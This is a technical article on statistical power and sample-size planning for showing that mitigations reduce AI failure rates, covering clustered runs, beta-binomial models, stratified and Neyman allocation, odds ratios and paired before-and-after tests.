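# Statistical power for detecting reductions in AI failure rates across models, prompts and deployment times

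## Failure rates, baselines and statistical power

Developers try to make AI systems fail less often by retraining a model, adding a filter, or rewriting the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each such change is a mitigation. To test one, an evaluator runs the system many times with it and many times without it, judges every run by a stated rule, and compares the two failure rates. A run is one response, or one completed task, by one model on one prompt, and the failure rate is the share of runs in which the system produced the unwanted behaviour. The baseline failure rate is the rate without the mitigation. Statistical power is the probability that such a comparison detects a real reduction of a given size.

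Suppose a model helps with a harmful request in 1% of runs, and a mitigation halves this rate to 0.5%. With 200 runs in each condition, the evaluator should expect two failures without the mitigation and one with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 20,000 runs in each condition, the expected counts are 200 and 100, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The sample size needed to detect this reduction is between 200 and 20,000 runs per condition.

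Current models fail at about these rates. For the September 2026 system card of Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model), Anthropic sent several models single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the claude.ai system prompt in place, Claude Opus 5 responded harmfully to 1.46% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.47%.

### Power and the sample-size formula

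The false-positive rate is the probability that a study shows an effect when the mitigation does nothing. Power is the probability that the study detects a real effect. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart surgeons, gives the conventional settings as a false-positive rate of 5% or 1% and power of 80% or 90%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest reduction that a design detects with the stated power. People who know the subject have to judge how small a reduction is worth detecting.

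Suppose the evaluator makes n independent runs in each of two groups, or arms, with failure rate p₁ without the mitigation and p₂ with it. For 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A single run either fails or does not, so its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the bracket by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates, which is the typical distance between the observed and true differences. A two-sided test detects an effect when the observed rates differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, whether the failure rate rose or fell. For the observed difference to exceed that threshold in 80% of studies, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

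In the running example, the two variances are 0.0099 and 0.004975, which sum to 0.014875. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.000025, gives 595. Multiplying that by the squared constant, 7.85 before rounding, gives about 4,670 runs per arm, or 9,340 in all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 4,670 for this halving, and 3,679 for a one-sided test, which looks only for a decrease. With 90% power, the two-sided test would need about 6,250 runs per arm.

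Few public test suites are near that size. Kaur simulated the power of eight of them to detect this halving and found 14.9% for the smallest (250 prompts) and 59.3% for the largest (2,100 prompts). Those values match a one-sided test; for a two-sided test, the formula gives about 47% even for the largest suite. The simulation used only each suite's number of prompts and assumed the 1% baseline for all eight, although one measures refusals of harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The results are therefore best read as estimates for tests of a given size rather than for these particular suites.

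The same formula, solved for p₂, gives the minimum detectable effect. With 2,000 runs per arm and a baseline of 1%, the mitigation would have to lower the failure rate to about 0.29% for the test to have 80% power. With 520 runs per arm and the same baseline, the test would have less than 80% power even if the mitigation eliminated the failure.

Underpowered studies also tend to overstate the effects they find. With 1,000 runs per arm, the running example has about 25% power, and an observed difference must reach roughly 0.76 percentage points to be statistically significant. The true difference is 0.5 points, so significant results mostly overstate it, often by half or more. Small samples can also produce false alarms. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that train on their own outputs, a ten-prompt probe showed the refusal rate falling by 10 points. With 50 prompts, the probe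 had 80% power only for changes of about 11 points or more, so the larger test could establish only that any drop in the refusal rate was smaller than that.

Comparing two systems' failure rates is harder than putting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so a clean result on a few hundred prompts is real evidence against a rate that high, but very little evidence that a mitigation halved the failure rate.

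The formula also assumes that observed rates follow a normal curve, which is a poor approximation when failures are few. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), the standard 95% interval based on this assumption sometimes contained the true value far less than 95% of the time, especially in small samples with rates near 0 or 1. With 4,670 runs per arm, the expected counts are about 47 failures in one arm and 23 in the other, enough for the approximation to work well. An exact method is safer when counts are in single digits.

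### Absolute and relative reductions

Halving a failure rate (a relative reduction) is the same as lowering it by half a percentage point (an absolute reduction) only when the baseline is 1%. At other baselines, the two targets can need very different sample sizes. The figures below come from the formula above, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

| Failure rate without and with the mitigation | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction | Runs per arm |
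|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 5 | 50% | 432 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 | 50% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.05 | 50% | 47,050 |
| 1% and 0.75% | 0.25 | 25% | 21,780 |
| 10% and 9.5% | 0.5 | 5% | 55,250 |

When the baseline failure rate drops tenfold and the relative reduction stays the same, the study has to be about ten times as large, because the variance in the numerator of the sample-size formula drops about tenfold while the squared difference in the denominator drops a hundredfold. Detecting a halving takes about 45 failures in the baseline arm, and at low rates those take a long time to collect. A fixed absolute reduction, by contrast, is harder to detect at a 10% baseline than at 1%, because the outcome varies more from run to run. Hickey and colleagues give the rule that halving the absolute effect quadruples the sample. At a 1% baseline, going from a 50% to a 25% reduction multiplies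 the sample by closer to 4.7, because the mitigated arm also fails more often and its results vary more.

For this reason, rules of thumb from capability testing work poorly for failure rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that about 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models that answer the same questions, and advised that new tests contain at least 1,000. That is sensible for scores in the middle of the scale, but a failure rate that starts at 1% cannot fall by three points.

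Reductions are easier to detect when the baseline failure rate is high. In August 2025 Anthropic described tests of a web-browsing agent in which attackers hid instructions in web pages. Without mitigations, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time over 123 test cases. Mitigations cut this to 11.2%, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. To detect that reduction with two independent sets of runs, the formula requires 143 runs per arm, so 123 was nearly enough. At a baseline of 1%, the same 123 cases would have produced about one failure.

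### Runs that resemble one another

Those 123 cases represented only 29 attack scenarios, so the formula's assumption that runs are independent is doubtful. A cluster is a group of runs that resemble one another, such as ten responses to one prompt, several variants of one scenario, or the traffic of one customer. If the first response to a prompt fails, the second is more likely to fail too, so it adds less information than a run on a new prompt would.

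The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = (variance between clusters) / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

Runs in the same cluster are no more alike than runs from different clusters when ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, they all have the same outcome, so ten runs give no more information than one. If failures are rare, even a modest ρ implies that they are concentrated in a small share of clusters. For example, an overall failure rate of 1% with ρ = 0.1 would result if about one prompt in eleven produced a failure 11% of the time and the rest never did.

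The average of m runs from one cluster has a variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times that of m independent runs, because each run's outcome is correlated with those of the other m − 1. This factor is called the design effect. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015), a review of medical trials that assign whole groups such as clinics to a treatment, multiplies the two-proportion formula by it. With ten runs per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises the sample size in the running example from 4,670 runs per arm to about 8,870, or 887 clusters of ten. With 25 runs per cluster, the design effect is 3.4 and the sample size is about 15,900 runs per arm.

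This holds when each cluster is entirely in one arm and all clusters are the same size. Running the same prompts in both arms changes the calculation because differences between prompts then partly cancel. Rutterford and colleagues warn that when cluster sizes vary, using the average size in the factor makes the study too small. They also recommend ρ for yes-or-no outcomes only if the proportion is not very small, so the correction is a rough guide at failure rates far below 1%.

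Most measurements of ρ on language models are higher than 0.1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and found values from 0.304 to 0.774. With ten runs per cluster, the running example would need between 17,400 and 37,200 runs per arm at those values. However, they describe success at tasks, usually at rates far from 1%, and the lowest value came from the case with the rarest outcome, a model that succeeded in 6.6% of runs on the hardest questions. Miller's figures, from reading-comprehension and mathematics tests with related questions, vary even more. Allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by between 1.10 and 3.05, which corresponds to design effects of about 1.2 and 9.3. An evaluator who has no measurement of ρ for the failure in question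 should plan for several values.

Clusters of ten are common in safety testing. For example, a test suite on covert influence campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 system card has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the correlation ρ between conversations in the same scenario is 0.1, the 160 conversations provide as much information as about 84 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much as about 29.

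A failure rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur cites the model card of Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts (1.2%). The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and it can't be calculated from the published figures.

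### These prompts, or all prompts like them

A comparison on a set of test prompts can support a claim about those prompts or about every prompt of the same kind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Failure rates can be defined in the same two ways, and the two rates have different uncertainty even when their estimates are equal.

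Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each and the failure rate is 1%, with ρ = 0.1. The standard error of the failure rate on these 100 prompts is 0.30 percentage points, and it reflects only random variation between runs. The standard error of the failure rate on all such prompts is 0.43 points, because it also includes variation from sampling the prompts. More runs per prompt would bring the first standard error towards zero but could not bring the second below 0.31. Running 1,000 different prompts once each would reach 0.31 with the same number of runs, which is why Mustahsan and colleagues advise spending a fixed budget on more tasks before more repetitions.

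Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, as NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, notes. A result for the fixed set is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a patch fixed a known list of failures, but a developer deciding whether to release a mitigation to the public usually needs one for the wider population. Even that result applies only to prompts like those in the test. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as strongly as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, and real attacks may resemble the test prompts more closely.

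### Baselines, effects and onset

Three kinds of variation complicate the simple comparison. First, baseline failure rates differ between models. Without a system prompt, the rates in Anthropic's 2026 tests ran from 2.91% for Claude Mythos 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. Second, a mitigation's effect can differ. Adding the claude.ai system prompt removed about 91% of Fable 5.1's failures but only about 60% of Opus 5's, though differences between the prompts may explain part of that gap. Third, a mitigation may begin to lower the failure rate only after its launch, and this onset may vary across deployments.

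## How differing baseline failure rates change the sample size

Some prompts make a system fail far more often than others. These differences alone don't make a reduction harder to detect, but they do when several runs share one source of risk, such as a prompt or a customer. They can make a reduction easier to detect when the evaluator knows in advance which prompts are risky.

Suppose that 90% of prompts are low-risk and fail in 0.1% of runs, while the other 10% are high-risk and fail in 9.1%. The overall failure rate is then

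0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

Before the mitigation, the high-risk tenth of the prompts produces 91% of the failures. The mitigation halves the failure rate in both groups, from 9.1% to 4.55% for the high-risk prompts and from 0.1% to 0.05% for the rest, so the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The sample-size formula gave 4,670 runs per arm for this reduction.

### Variance between and within prompts

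Let Y equal 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of prompt i, and p the average of these rates over all prompts. The variance of Y has two parts:

variance of Y = (variance of pᵢ between prompts) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within prompts)

Without the mitigation, the example gives

between prompts: 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.091 − 0.01)² = 0.000729

within prompts: 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.091 × 0.909 = 0.009171

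The sum is 0.0099, or 0.01 × 0.99, which is the variance if every prompt failed 1% of the time. For any set of baselines, the between-prompt part is the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the within-prompt part is p minus the average of pᵢ², so they add up to p − p², or p(1 − p). If the prompts differ more but p stays the same, the between-prompt part grows and the within-prompt part shrinks by the same amount. With the mitigation, the between-prompt part is 0.000182 and the within-prompt part is 0.004793, which sum to 0.004975, or 0.005 × 0.995.

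An evaluator who draws a fresh prompt for every run still needs 4,670 runs per arm. Each run has a 1% chance of failure, and the results follow the same distribution whether all prompts are equally likely to cause a failure or a tenth of them cause most failures.

### Runs that share a prompt, a template or a deployment

The two parts separate once the evaluator runs each prompt more than once. With N prompts and m runs of each, the observed failure rate has variance

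(1/N) × (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / m)

Running each prompt more times reduces only the within-prompt part of the variance. In the example, the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.000729 / 0.0099 = 0.074 without the mitigation and 0.037 with it. If each arm has its own prompts, each run ten times, the study needs about 725 prompts per arm, or 7,250 runs. With 100 runs per prompt, it needs about 330 prompts per arm, or 33,000 runs. Each arm needs at least 287 prompts, no matter how many times each is run.

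The same calculation applies to larger clusters, such as deployments. Suppose risk depends on the deployment, and a tenth of customers use the system in ways that make it fail 9.1% of the time. A study with ten deployments per arm and 467 runs from each has 4,670 runs per arm, but each arm has a 35% chance of containing no high-risk deployment. The study would need nearly 300 deployments per arm for adequate power. Similarly, if the evaluator generates thousands of prompts from 20 templates, and the template determines the risk, the study has only 20 clusters.

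In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They found values of ρ from 0.59 to 0.95, generally higher than those for AI agents. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Confidence intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

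### The beta-binomial model

The design effect gives the variance of failure counts, but not the chance of each count. When most prompts never fail and a few fail repeatedly, an evaluator may want the whole distribution, and the beta-binomial model supplies it. The model has two steps. Each prompt draws its own failure rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. Then each run of that prompt fails independently at that rate. The probability of k failures in m runs is

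P(k) = C(m, k) × B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m and B is the beta function. The parameters follow from the average failure rate p and the correlation ρ:

a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

The variance of the count is mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], so the design effect is exact under this model.

With the example's p and ρ, a is about 0.126 and b about 12.45. The beta-binomial model then predicts that 7.3% of prompts fail at least once in ten runs, compared with the true figure of 7.0% for the two groups and 9.6% for independent runs at a uniform 1% failure rate. At 150 runs per prompt, the gap is larger, with 28% under the model and 22.5% for the two groups. Two populations of prompts can have the same mean failure rate and correlation but differ in how many prompts fail very rarely.

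Real test data broadly support using a beta distribution to describe how rates vary between items. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, reports that beta-binomial models predicted repeated attempts much better than binomial models, which treat attempts on an item as independent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) models success rates per question with a beta distribution whose parameters are the model's average score and one minus that score. These parameters always sum to 1, so ρ = 0.5 whatever the average.

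Unsafe responses show similar correlations at much lower rates. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test organised by policy-based risk categories. They ran each prompt five times and then, separately, 150 times. The overall failure rate was almost the same in both cases, at 7.50% and 7.54% for Qwen and 0.63% both times for Gemma. But the share of prompts with at least one failure rose from 13.5% to 27.3% for Qwen and from 1.5% to 5.1% for Gemma.

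Fitting the beta-binomial formula to the five-run figures gives ρ of about 0.63 for Qwen and 0.48 for Gemma. Gemma's failure rate is close to the running example's 1%, so correlations as high as those of AI agents are plausible for rare failures too. The fit underestimates how many prompts fail at least once in 150 runs on Gemma, predicting 3.7% when the observed figure is 5.1%. Some of the correlation may also come from the automated judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of responses and may repeat the same mistake on similar responses.

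In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) allow for more irregular populations by mixing up to four beta distributions. They also apply the model to prompt templates instead of questions to estimate how much scores vary with wording. Their version still assumes that runs of the same prompt are independent given its failure rate. Zhou and colleagues point out that stored responses or a change in the provider's system during the test would violate this assumption.

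### Sampling the groups separately

If the evaluator can sort prompts into low-risk and high-risk before running them, the differences in baseline become useful. Stratification means sampling each group separately and then weighting each group's observed failure rate by its share of all prompts. Let W be a group's share, S the standard deviation of a single run in that group, and n the number of runs the group receives. The variance of the weighted failure rate in one arm is the sum over groups of

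W² × S² / n

Under proportional allocation, each group receives runs in proportion to its share, so 10% of the runs go to high-risk prompts. This removes the chance variation in how many high-risk prompts each arm happens to contain, and with it the between-group variance. In the example only the within-prompt parts remain:

0.009171 + 0.004793 = 0.013964

7.85 × 0.013964 / 0.000025 ≈ 4,380 runs per arm

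Proportional stratification reduces the required sample size by 6%. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) reviews the textbook result that this method always has a smaller variance than simple random sampling when the population is large. The reduction is small here because even a high-risk prompt fails less than one time in ten, so knowing a prompt's risk does little to predict whether a single run will fail.

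Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, samples each group in proportion to W × S. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this rule by minimising the sum of W²S²/n for a fixed total number of runs. At the minimum, the last run added to each group reduces the variance by the same amount, W²S²/n², so W × S / n must be equal across groups. The variance in one arm is then the square of the sum of W × S, divided by the arm's total number of runs.

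| | Low-risk: W × S | High-risk: W × S | Sum | Sum squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mitigation | 0.9 × 0.0316 = 0.0284 | 0.1 × 0.2876 = 0.0288 | 0.0572 | 0.00327 |
| With the mitigation | 0.9 × 0.0224 = 0.0201 | 0.1 × 0.2084 = 0.0208 | 0.0410 | 0.00168 |

The squared sums add up to 0.00495, and

7.85 × 0.00495 / 0.000025 ≈ 1,550 runs per arm

This is a third of the original sample. About half the runs now go to the high-risk tenth of prompts, so the evaluator samples them at nine times the rate of the others.

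The figure of 1,550 is somewhat optimistic. Low-risk prompts receive about 770 runs per arm, which would produce an average of 0.8 failures without the mitigation and 0.4 with it. In roughly a third of such studies, the low-risk group would have no failures in either arm, so the usual variance estimate for that group would be zero even though the group contributes half the true variance. The evaluator should check the plan with an exact calculation or a simulation.

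Another remedy is to use a prior distribution, which keeps the estimate away from zero but can also determine the result. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) simulated a comparison in which a standard resampling method found no clear difference between two models and a beta-binomial model correctly favoured the better one. But the priors were equivalent to about 4,000 observations and already favoured the better model by 2.5 points.

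Testing only high-risk prompts looks cheaper still. The rate there falls from 9.1% to 4.55%, so

7.85 × (0.0827 + 0.0434) / 0.0455² ≈ 480 runs per arm

| Design | Share of runs on high-risk prompts | Runs per arm | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 10% | 4,670 | Reduction over all prompts |
| Proportional stratification | 10% | 4,380 | Reduction over all prompts |
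| Neyman allocation | about 50% | 1,550 | Reduction over all prompts |
| High-risk prompts only | 100% | 480 | Reduction on high-risk prompts |

The 480 runs don't measure the mitigation's effect on the other 90% of prompts. If the mitigation halved the failure rate on high-risk prompts but raised it on low-risk prompts from 0.1% to 0.61%, the overall rate would not change, but the high-risk test would still show a halving. Testing only high-risk prompts suits a mitigation that acts only on those prompts, such as a filter for one topic, provided the evaluator has checked that it doesn't change the failure rate on other prompts.

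An uneven split between the arms helps much less than an uneven split between the groups. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) gives the proportional increase in variance from using equal arms instead of the optimal split as the squared difference between the arms' standard deviations, divided by the square of their sum. The increase is about 3% in the running example, so equal arms are a sensible default.

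### When the mitigation works in only one group

So far the mitigation has halved both rates, so the relative effect is the same in each group, but the absolute reductions are 0.05 and 4.55 percentage points. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) makes the general point that whether an effect varies between groups can depend on the measure. An evaluator who says that a mitigation works equally well everywhere therefore has to specify the measure.

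If the mitigation halves failures only on high-risk prompts, the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.545%, and simple random sampling needs about 5,810 runs per arm to detect the change. If it halves failures only on low-risk prompts, which make up nine in ten prompts, the overall rate falls to 0.955%, and detecting the change would take about 750,000 runs per arm. Sampling only low-risk prompts would reduce this to about 47,000 runs per arm, because high-risk failures would no longer obscure the difference.

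A mitigation can also lower the average failure rate while raising the rate for some prompts. Suppose it cuts the failure rate of high-risk prompts from 9.1% to 2.3% but triples that of low-risk prompts from 0.1% to 0.3%. The overall rate is then 0.23% + 0.27% = 0.5%, the same halving as in the running example. A study that reports only the overall rate would find the same reduction, with the same power, as if the mitigation had helped on all prompts. Customers who send only low-risk prompts would see three times as many failures.

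Reporting the groups separately can reveal such a pattern, but a study sized to detect the overall effect is usually too small to do so. To distinguish a mitigation that halves failures in both groups from one that works only on high-risk prompts, the evaluator has to compare the relative reductions in the two groups. With simple random sampling, this takes about 41,000 runs per arm, nearly nine times the 4,670 needed for the overall test. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where 4,670 runs would produce about four failures in the baseline arm. If a study of that size finds no significant difference between the groups, this is therefore only weak evidence that the mitigation works equally well in both.

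### Odds ratios within groups and overall

Many analysts compare yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which reports an odds ratio. If the failure rate is p, the odds of failure are p / (1 − p). The odds ratio is the odds with the mitigation divided by the odds without it. Unlike the difference or ratio of two failure rates, an odds ratio can be the same in every group but different when the analyst pools the groups.

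*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (Morris, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 40 patients in two equal groups. The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 overall, even though each group has equal numbers of treated and untreated patients. If one group were three times as large, the overall odds ratio would be 6.

When groups share one odds ratio but differ in baseline rate, the pooled odds ratio lies closer to 1 than the shared one. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, trace this to the order of two operations. For a fixed odds ratio, the graph of new rate against baseline rate is a curve, so applying it to each group and then averaging gives a different answer from averaging the baselines first. For a fixed difference or ratio of rates, the graph is a straight line and the order does not matter.

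The gap is small at low failure rates, because odds and rates are nearly equal there. If the mitigation halves the odds in both groups of the running example, the pooled odds ratio is 0.519. An evaluator who applied 0.5 to the overall 1% baseline would plan about 4,730 runs per arm but need about 5,180.

Sample-size estimates can be much further off for attack tests with high success rates. Suppose half the attack prompts succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, and a mitigation halves the odds in each group. The success rates fall to 81.8% and 5.3%, and the overall rate falls from 50% to 43.5%, a pooled odds ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who applies an odds ratio of 0.5 to the 50% baseline would expect a fall to 33.3% and plan about 133 runs per arm. The test actually needs about 930 runs per arm, and with 133 it has about 18% power. If the evaluator samples the two groups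 proportionally and compares their weighted rates, about 360 runs per arm are enough.

Adjusting for the group increases the test's power, even though the standard error of the within-group odds ratio is at least as large as that of the pooled one. Daniel and colleagues explain that the two standard errors belong to different quantities. The within-group odds ratio is further from 1, by more than enough to offset its larger standard error. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) notes that both odds ratios equal 1 when the mitigation has no effect. The two tests therefore have the same null hypothesis, so it makes sense to compare their power.

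The safest plan is to write down the expected failure rate for each group in each arm, average the rates within each arm, and convert to an odds ratio only at the end. An evaluator can use a published odds ratio in a power calculation only if they know which variables the analysis adjusted for.

### Wrong guesses and adaptive allocation

Neyman allocation depends on each group's standard deviation, which researchers must estimate before running the study. Moderate errors in these estimates increase the required sample size only slightly. The figures below keep the running example's true failure rates and change only the share of runs on high-risk prompts, in both arms.

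| Share of runs on high-risk prompts | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20,190 |
| 10% (proportional) | 4,380 |
| 25% | 2,090 |
| 50% (close to Neyman) | 1,550 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 4,250 |
| 99% | 38,510 |

An evaluator who overestimated or underestimated the failure rate of low-risk prompts by a factor of nine would give those prompts about 75% or 25% of the runs, respectively, and would need about a third more runs than with the ideal allocation. Only extreme allocations require more runs than proportional sampling.

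Errors in the assumed failure rates also affect how many runs are needed. Suppose the evaluator plans 1,550 runs per arm, split evenly between the groups, and low-risk prompts turn out to fail 0.5% of the time. Power falls from 80% to about 60% because the low-risk group's results are much noisier than expected, even though the overall failure rate is also higher, which would normally increase power.

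Larger samples cannot correct an error in the share of prompts assigned to each risk group. If high-risk prompts make up 5% of real use and the evaluator weights them at 10%, the study will estimate a baseline of 1% instead of the true 0.55%. Kaur argues more broadly that a harm rate is a property of the model, the elicitation method and the scoring rule together, so group rates from another test may not carry over even for the same model.

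Evaluators can run a pilot instead of guessing, but small pilots are unreliable when failures are rare. With 100 pilot runs on low-risk prompts, there is a 90% chance of no failures. An evaluator who puts the resulting variance estimate of zero into the Neyman formula would give that group no further runs. Yamin describes the same problem in two-arm experiments. In simulations based on economic field experiments, with 30 pilot observations, the average loss of this plug-in rule was infinite in six of nine settings. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that the rule can do worse than equal allocation when outcomes have heavy tails, as measured by kurtosis. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs has a kurtosis of about 1,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

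Yamin's alternative uses the pilot to compute a range of plausible standard deviations and picks the allocation that minimizes the worst loss over that range. With little data it stays near the default allocation, and it moves towards Neyman's as the range narrows. In the simulations, its average loss never exceeded that of the default by more than 0.09 percentage points. But it adapts slowly. With 500 pilot observations in a stratified design, it had captured 47% of the available gain.

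Other methods keep adjusting as results arrive. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) randomly draws a plausible variance for each group, given the data so far, and takes the next observation from the group where it would reduce the overall variance most. A group with few observations still has an uncertain variance, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high and the group is sampled again. In tests on five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%, the overall variance stayed within about 15% of the ideal, while equal allocation was 36% to 49% above it. A rule that relied only on the current estimates was up to 79 times worse than the ideal. The lowest error rate tested was still 20 times that of the low-risk prompts here, so the results do not establish how the method performs when a group may go hundreds of runs without a failure.

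Adapting the number of runs to each prompt is harder, because each prompt supplies so little data. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a short pilot on every task with a beta-binomial model that shares information between tasks. On 107 combinations of language model and test, with 8 to 64 runs per task, this cut the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with running every task equally often. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have cut it by about 60%. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming. At a 1% failure rate, nearly all prompts would show no failures in a pilot of a few runs.

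An evaluator can also predict risk without running the target model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, ask a smaller model each question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers vary. On academic and image-based tests, this saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.5, and their formula adds 0.75 to every estimate, so the sampling rates of two groups can differ by a factor of at most 1.67, compared with nine in the running example. This protects against bad predictions but gives up most of the gain when failures are concentrated.

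Such predictions work better for safety failures on some models than on others. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the wording of prompts and the five-run results, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. On Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth failed at least once in the 150 further runs, compared with 16.0% of all ranked prompts. On Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. They ranked the prompts to find failures, and a ranking can do that without giving the group failure rates that a power calculation needs.

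Morikawa and colleagues warn that allocating runs to estimate one overall average can leave too few for small or low-variance groups that matter for safety, and recommend a minimum quota for each group. In the running example, reserving at least a quarter of the runs for low-risk prompts keeps the requirement at or below about 2,050 runs per arm, even if the pilot found no low-risk failures.

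## Before-and-after tests on the same prompts

Evaluators who can't sort prompts by risk in advance can instead run the same prompts with and without the mitigation and compare the outcomes prompt by prompt, which statisticians call pairing. This helps keep differences between prompts from hiding the mitigation's effect. A prompt that often makes the system fail tends to do so in both versions, so part of its difficulty cancels when the results are subtracted. Miller recommended pairing for language-model tests in 2024, reasoning that two models usually do badly on some of the same questions, so pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference without additional testing.

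The saving depends on how consistently the same prompts fail. In the running example, it is 5% with one run per prompt and 31% with ten.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let pᵢ be the failure rate of prompt i without the mitigation, qᵢ its failure rate with it, and dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ the reduction on that prompt. With N prompts and m runs of each prompt in each version, the observed reduction has variance

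(1/N) × [variance of dᵢ + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / m]

This is the earlier split into between-prompt and within-prompt variance, applied to differences. The between-prompt part is now

variance of dᵢ = variance of pᵢ + variance of qᵢ − 2 × covariance of pᵢ and qᵢ

If each arm had its own prompts, the covariance would be zero. Pairing doesn't reduce the within-prompt variance, because the randomness in each run is independent of the others.

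In the two-group example, a tenth of prompts fail in 9.1% of runs and the rest in 0.1%, and the mitigation halves both rates. Every dᵢ is then half of pᵢ, so the variance of dᵢ is a quarter of 0.000729, or 0.000182. With separate prompts in each arm, the between-prompt part would be 0.000729 + 0.000182 = 0.000911, so pairing removes four fifths of it. The within-prompt part is 0.009171 + 0.004793 = 0.013964 either way. For 80% power in a two-sided test,

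one run per prompt: 7.85 × (0.000182 + 0.013964) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,440 prompts

ten runs per prompt: 7.85 × (0.000182 + 0.001396) / 0.000025 ≈ 500 prompts

| Prompts in the two arms | Runs per prompt in each arm | Prompts per arm | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 4,670 | 4,670 |
| Same | 1 | 4,440 | 4,440 |
| Different | 10 | 725 | 7,250 |
| Same | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Different | 100 | 330 | 33,000 |
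| Same | 100 | 101 | 10,100 |

Pairing saves more prompts than the table shows, because both arms use the same prompts. With ten runs per prompt, the paired test needs 500 prompts in total and the unpaired test needs 1,450.

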